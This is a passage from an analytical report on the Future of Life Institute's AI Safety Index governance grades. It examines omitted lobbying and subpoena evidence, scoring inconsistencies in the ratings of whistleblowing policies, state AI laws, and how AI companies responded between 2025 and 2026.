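FLI omitted two major developments that were public before it stopped collecting evidence in November 2025. The first was election spending. In August, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network built around political committees called super PACs. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate with their campaigns (SiliconANGLE, *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), the network had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose two founders pledged $50 million.

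The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two other groups, one focused on California and one on state candidates across the country. This information would have been useful next to Meta's entry on SB 53, which reads "No public stance". A company that spends this much to influence who writes California's laws is hardly neutral about them, even if it never comments on a particular bill.

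Brockman's contribution is less direct evidence about OpenAI, because he gave his own money. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any super PAC. But FLI counts leaders' personal actions when it assesses other companies. The only position it lists for xAI is a post by Elon Musk supporting SB 1047, and it credits Z.ai for the superintelligence statement because Zhang signed it. By the same standard, a large political donation by OpenAI's president belonged in the evidence.

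The second omission was OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, including Encode and FLI itself. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), the recipients called the demands overly broad and a form of legal intimidation. One recipient was the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Its only employee, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

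OpenAI said it wanted to find out who was behind its critics. That would explain questions about funding better than it explains why OpenAI asked Calvin for all private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October Calvin had heard nothing more.

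FLI had reason to be careful about the subpoenas, because including them would have meant using its report card in a dispute to which it was a party. Leaving them out still favoured OpenAI, and could have affected its overall grade. OpenAI's overall score was 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the omitted evidence had lowered its Information Sharing score from a B to a B-, its overall score would have been 2.26, a C.

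### Laws and election spending since the grading

The fight over preemption began before the grading and intensified soon after it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, nine days after FLI published the index, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself, because that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

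States continued to legislate. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and most of its duties were due to start in January 2027. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it. OpenAI presented its support as a step towards a common baseline among the states. SB 315 was the first binding safety bill in FLI's record that OpenAI backed, although reviewers complained that the company had reversed its position on Illinois legislation within a month.

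FLI added some of the election spending to its Summer 2026 report. Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million, and by May it had spent almost $16 million on candidates who favoured a national framework for AI. Leading the Future opposed rules including mandatory safety testing before release and liability requirements. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. FLI still did not mention Meta's political groups or OpenAI's subpoenas.

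Anthropic's donation came from the company itself, so it is more direct evidence of corporate lobbying than Brockman's personal donation. Its purpose is closer to what FLI wants, and it earns credit on FLI's scale. But both sides are paying to influence who will regulate them, and anyone who worries about AI companies' political power has reason to object to both.

Reviewers in 2026 criticized OpenAI's link to Leading the Future and its shifting positions on state laws, and the company's Information Sharing grade fell from a B to a B-. Google DeepMind's grade rose from a C to a B- even though reviewers called the company "largely uncooperative on policy", so lobbying evidently remained only one part of the grade.

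## How have the grades changed, and how did companies respond?

Anthropic had the best governance grade in Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but its grade fell from an A- to a B- and then rose to a B. The fall probably reflects changes in the index more than changes at the company, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was rating Anthropic's whistleblowing policy much higher than before. Anthropic has since published that policy. By June 2026 Google, Meta and xAI still had not published theirs, although FLI had urged all three to do so a year earlier.

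### The grades, edition by edition

The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies and had seven reviewers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Before the next edition FLI revised its indicators and shortened the company survey, two reviewers dropped out and one joined. Summer 2025 is therefore the earliest useful baseline. The later editions differ in these ways:

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
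|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers on the panel | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Governance indicators | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 3 | 5 | 5 |

These are the governance grades, with scores in brackets where FLI's reports give them:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- (3.70) | B- (2.82) | B |
| OpenAI | C- (1.70) | C+ (2.54) | C |
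| Google DeepMind | D (1.00) | C- (1.80) | C- |
| Meta | D- (0.85) | D (1.28) | D+ |
| xAI | C- (1.85) | D (1.20) | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ (1.35) | D (1.08) | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ (1.35) | D (1.14) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not assessed | D+ (1.34) | D- |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Not assessed | F |

The governance grades are hardest to compare between the two 2025 editions, because the Summer 2025 governance domain included lobbying, which FLI moved to Information Sharing in Winter 2025. The Winter 2025 methodology chapter lists the indicators that FLI added and removed but doesn't mention this move, so readers could easily miss that the two grades measure different things. The Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 grades are easier to compare because they use the same four indicators, although the panel changed again.

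### Why did Anthropic's grade fall?

New facts about Anthropic do not explain the change in its grade well. Between the two 2025 editions, Anthropic kept its legal structure, and FLI found no new case of retaliation. Anthropic also answered the survey for the first time, and its policy-quality score rose from 2.44 to 4.7. Everything FLI recorded about Anthropic under the four remaining indicators was the same as before or better.

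Dropping the lobbying indicator explains much more of the change in grades. The Future of Life Institute reported in Summer 2025 that reviewers had given lobbying significant weight. They gave Anthropic and xAI credit for their positions on state laws and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety laws.

If lobbying had mattered that much, removing it should have lowered the scores of Anthropic and xAI and raised those of the other three. Anthropic did lose 0.88 points and xAI 0.65, while OpenAI gained 0.84, Google DeepMind 0.80 and Meta 0.43. Removing lobbying also made whistleblowing a larger share of the indicators, three out of four instead of three out of five. This was a relatively weak area for Anthropic, which had not yet published a whistleblowing policy.

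The pattern is not proof, because other factors could explain why some of these companies' grades changed. OpenAI had settled its restructuring on better terms than reviewers had feared, and Google had answered the survey. xAI's grade fell partly because FLI corrected a mistake. In Summer 2025, FLI listed xAI as a benefit corporation, but xAI had secretly given up that status a year earlier, which journalists only revealed in August 2025. The evidence contains no such alternative explanation for Anthropic.

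A change in who did the grading could also have lowered Anthropic's score. All seven governance scores in Summer 2025 are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with two graders. One, three or five graders could not have produced all of these scores, and four or six would be unlikely to. So there were probably only two graders, in which case both must have given Anthropic an A-. In Winter 2025 there were probably five.

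If the original two graders had given Anthropic an A- again, three new graders giving two Cs and a B- would have brought the average down to exactly 2.82. The actual grades are confidential, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind about Anthropic. The panel's formal membership changed little (Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined and nobody left), and the number of people who graded this domain mattered more.

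Moving the lobbying indicator is still the better explanation, because it also explains the direction the other four American companies' grades moved. Either way, Anthropic's fall from A- to B- is not evidence that it became less accountable in 2025.

### Can the policy-quality scores be compared?

The Future of Life Institute's ratings of whistleblowing policies look more comparable across editions than the grades do, because it used the same 29 items in Summer 2025 as in the later editions and averaged them in the same way. The Summer 2025 table also rated the international standard ISO 37002 at 8.35 out of 10, higher than any company's policy.

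| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not assessed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Not assessed | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

But FLI's staff did not mark consistently from one edition to the next. Meta is the best test, because it answered neither survey in 2025 and FLI cited the same three sources for it both times: a code of conduct, a harassment policy and an outside reporting hotline. Yet Meta's marks changed on seven items. It went from 0 to 10 for having a reporting channel run by an outside provider, and from 10 to 0 for confirming receipt of a report within seven days. These changes largely cancelled out, so Meta's total barely moved,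 but inconsistent marking could affect another company's total more, since the seven-day item alone is worth up to 0.4 points of the final score.

Google's rise in 2025 is too large to be due to chance in the marking. About half of it came from the category on AI safety, where Google's score rose from 0.5 to 9 after it told FLI that its policy protects employees who report problems such as breaches of its safety framework. Google may have had these protections all along, so the rise shows that it disclosed more, not necessarily that it treats whistleblowers better.

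Anthropic's score also rose after it answered the survey for the first time, and it would have risen more if FLI had marked consistently. In Summer 2025, FLI gave Anthropic 7 points for measuring how well its system works and 8 for outside certification. In Winter 2025, FLI gave it zero for both. With those 15 points, Anthropic would have scored 5.3 instead of 4.7.

OpenAI answered both surveys, and FLI cited the same published policy, dated October 2024, in both editions. OpenAI's gain of about 1.2 points must therefore have come from different survey answers or more generous marking.

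The fall in xAI's score is the hardest to explain. xAI answered both surveys too, but its score in the AI safety category fell from 6 to 0, which accounts for 1.2 of the 1.3 points it lost. In Summer 2025, FLI had given it full marks for protecting employees who report that the company deceived regulators or the public. The scoring tables don't include a reason for the change. xAI may have answered differently, or FLI may have read similar answers more strictly.

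The 2026 table also has problems. OpenAI, Google and Meta each dropped from 10 to 0 for anonymous two-way communication with whistleblowers. All three are unlikely to have abandoned it within a few months, especially since SB 53 had just made anonymous internal reporting compulsory in California. A more plausible explanation is that FLI applied a stricter standard.

Three of the 2026 totals also don't match their item scores. Google received 10 on all four AI safety items, but FLI entered the category average as 9. Correcting this would raise Google's total from 5.6 to 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic. xAI's total should be 1.2 and Mistral's only 0.1. With these corrections, four American companies are still far ahead of everyone else, but the order of the top three is no more reliable than it was in Winter 2025.

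### What companies did after the grading

More companies have begun to answer FLI's survey, which is the most direct way they can respond to the index. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied in Summer 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in Winter 2025, and Meta in 2026. A company risks little by answering, since FLI can't check the answers, but they did put details on the public record that outsiders couldn't otherwise see.

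Publishing a policy is a bigger step, because employees, journalists and courts can then hold the company to its wording. In Summer 2025 FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do this, and only Anthropic followed the advice.

In its Winter 2025 survey answers, Anthropic had promised a public version. The Future of Life Institute lists the resulting document as the company's policy on retaliation and on noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. One part of the 2026 grading sheet dates the document to February 2026, and another refers to a version of 24 March. The document describes what employees can report and how to do so, how the company investigates, and how it protects confidentiality.

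Anthropic also lost points on one item after publishing its policy. Based on the survey, FLI had given it 10 points for protecting employees who go to the media when other channels fail. In 2026, FLI cited the published policy as its source and gave Anthropic 0 on that item. Anthropic's overall score still rose, partly because FLI now gave it full marks for making the policy accessible, protecting the people who handle reports and having well-resourced investigators.

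OpenAI's policy was already public, and the company issued a new version on 12 January 2026. FLI raised OpenAI's marks from 0 to 10 both for confirming receipt within seven days and for reporting back within three months.

The other companies published much less:

- **Google** still relies on its code of conduct, with further details only in its survey answers.
- **Meta** has a whistleblower and complaint policy that covered employees can read but outsiders can't. It told FLI that it was also drafting a procedure for AI risks. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would eventually reach Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, as well as an internal governance team.
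- **xAI** has published no policy. FLI based its 2026 score on xAI's answers from the previous autumn.
- **DeepSeek and Z.ai** have published nothing that FLI could find, and Alibaba Cloud has only the old code of ethics.

Mistral says that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy either.

### Was it the index or the law?

SB 53 probably did more than the index to change the content of the policies. Since January 2026 the law has protected employees of frontier developers who tell the authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to let employees raise such concerns anonymously through an internal channel, and to send those employees monthly updates on the investigation and the developer's response. Illinois's SB 315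 contains similar duties.

Meta's draft procedure shows the law's influence most clearly. It covers breaches of Meta's own safety framework, and for the other dangers that employees could report it uses SB 53's phrase, "specific and substantial danger". A company trying only to please FLI's reviewers would have had no reason to copy that phrase. OpenAI's new policy also appeared within two weeks of the law taking effect, and a company that has to send monthly updates can easily promise feedback within three months. The seven-day confirmation is not among the SB 53 duties that FLI lists, but it is one of the practices on which FLI had given OpenAI a zero, so the index may have had some influence there.

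The law is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to publish. None of the duties that FLI describes requires a company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice mentions publication on a website as one way to make a policy available to workers, but Google also signed the Code and has not published its policy. A separate campaign asked AI companies to publish their policies, as FLI did, so Anthropic's decision can't be credited to either of them alone.

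Press coverage probably put little pressure on companies over their whistleblowing policies. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, and The Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* both led with the low grades for existential safety. When the next edition came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on companies' weakened promises to pause development. A company worried about headlines would have had more urgent things to fix than its whistleblowing policy. According to FLI, OpenAI decided to publish its policy only after journalists had revealed the company's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. That scandal seems to have prompted publication, which a year of low grades did not do at Google, Meta or xAI.

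### The July 2026 grades

The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers evidence up to 3 June. It gives letter grades for governance but no scores, so the size of each change is uncertain. If FLI converted scores to letters as before, Anthropic gained about 0.2 to 0.5 points and OpenAI lost about 0.2 to 0.5. Google's score may not have changed, and Meta's rise from D to D+ could be as small as 0.02 points.

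Reviewers praised the leading companies for offering several reporting channels and for covering AI-specific concerns, such as misleading statements to regulators. They found the policies much weaker on what happens after someone makes a report. Even the best companies scored at or near zero for checking that their reporting systems work.

The reviewers' main complaint was that companies' conduct did not match their policies, and Meta was the clearest example. Its policy-quality score had more than doubled since Winter 2025, but it was still enforcing the non-disparagement agreement against its former employee Sarah Wynn-Williams, and her lawyer said that he was also barred from promoting her book. This may be why Meta's grade improved only slightly.

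At OpenAI, reviewers pointed to the firing of an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026. She had opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. The timing doesn't show that she was fired for her opposition. The firing is the most likely reason OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, because it is the only new negative evidence about the company in the governance sheet and OpenAI's policy-quality score had gone up.

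Google DeepMind kept its C- despite a new employment dispute. An AI engineer told a British employment tribunal that Google had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes this account. The case is more relevant than the earlier complaints from Google's sales and cloud staff because it concerns DeepMind directly.

The drops at the bottom of the table are harder to connect with anything the companies did. The entries for DeepSeek and Z.ai were as empty as in Winter 2025, yet both companies went from a D to an F. Alibaba Cloud fell from a D+ to a D-, and reviewers cited a 2021 retaliation case that the previous panel had also seen. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left the panel, and Robert Trager of Oxford University had joined. The new panel seems to have applied FLI's definition of an F more literally.

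xAI's fall to an F is only slightly easier to explain. Its new owner, SpaceX, was the one significant addition to its entry, and FLI reported no new safeguards or new cases of retaliation. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, after replying to both of the 2025 editions. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply either, and Z.ai again skipped the questions on whistleblowing. That left Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which received the four highest governance grades.
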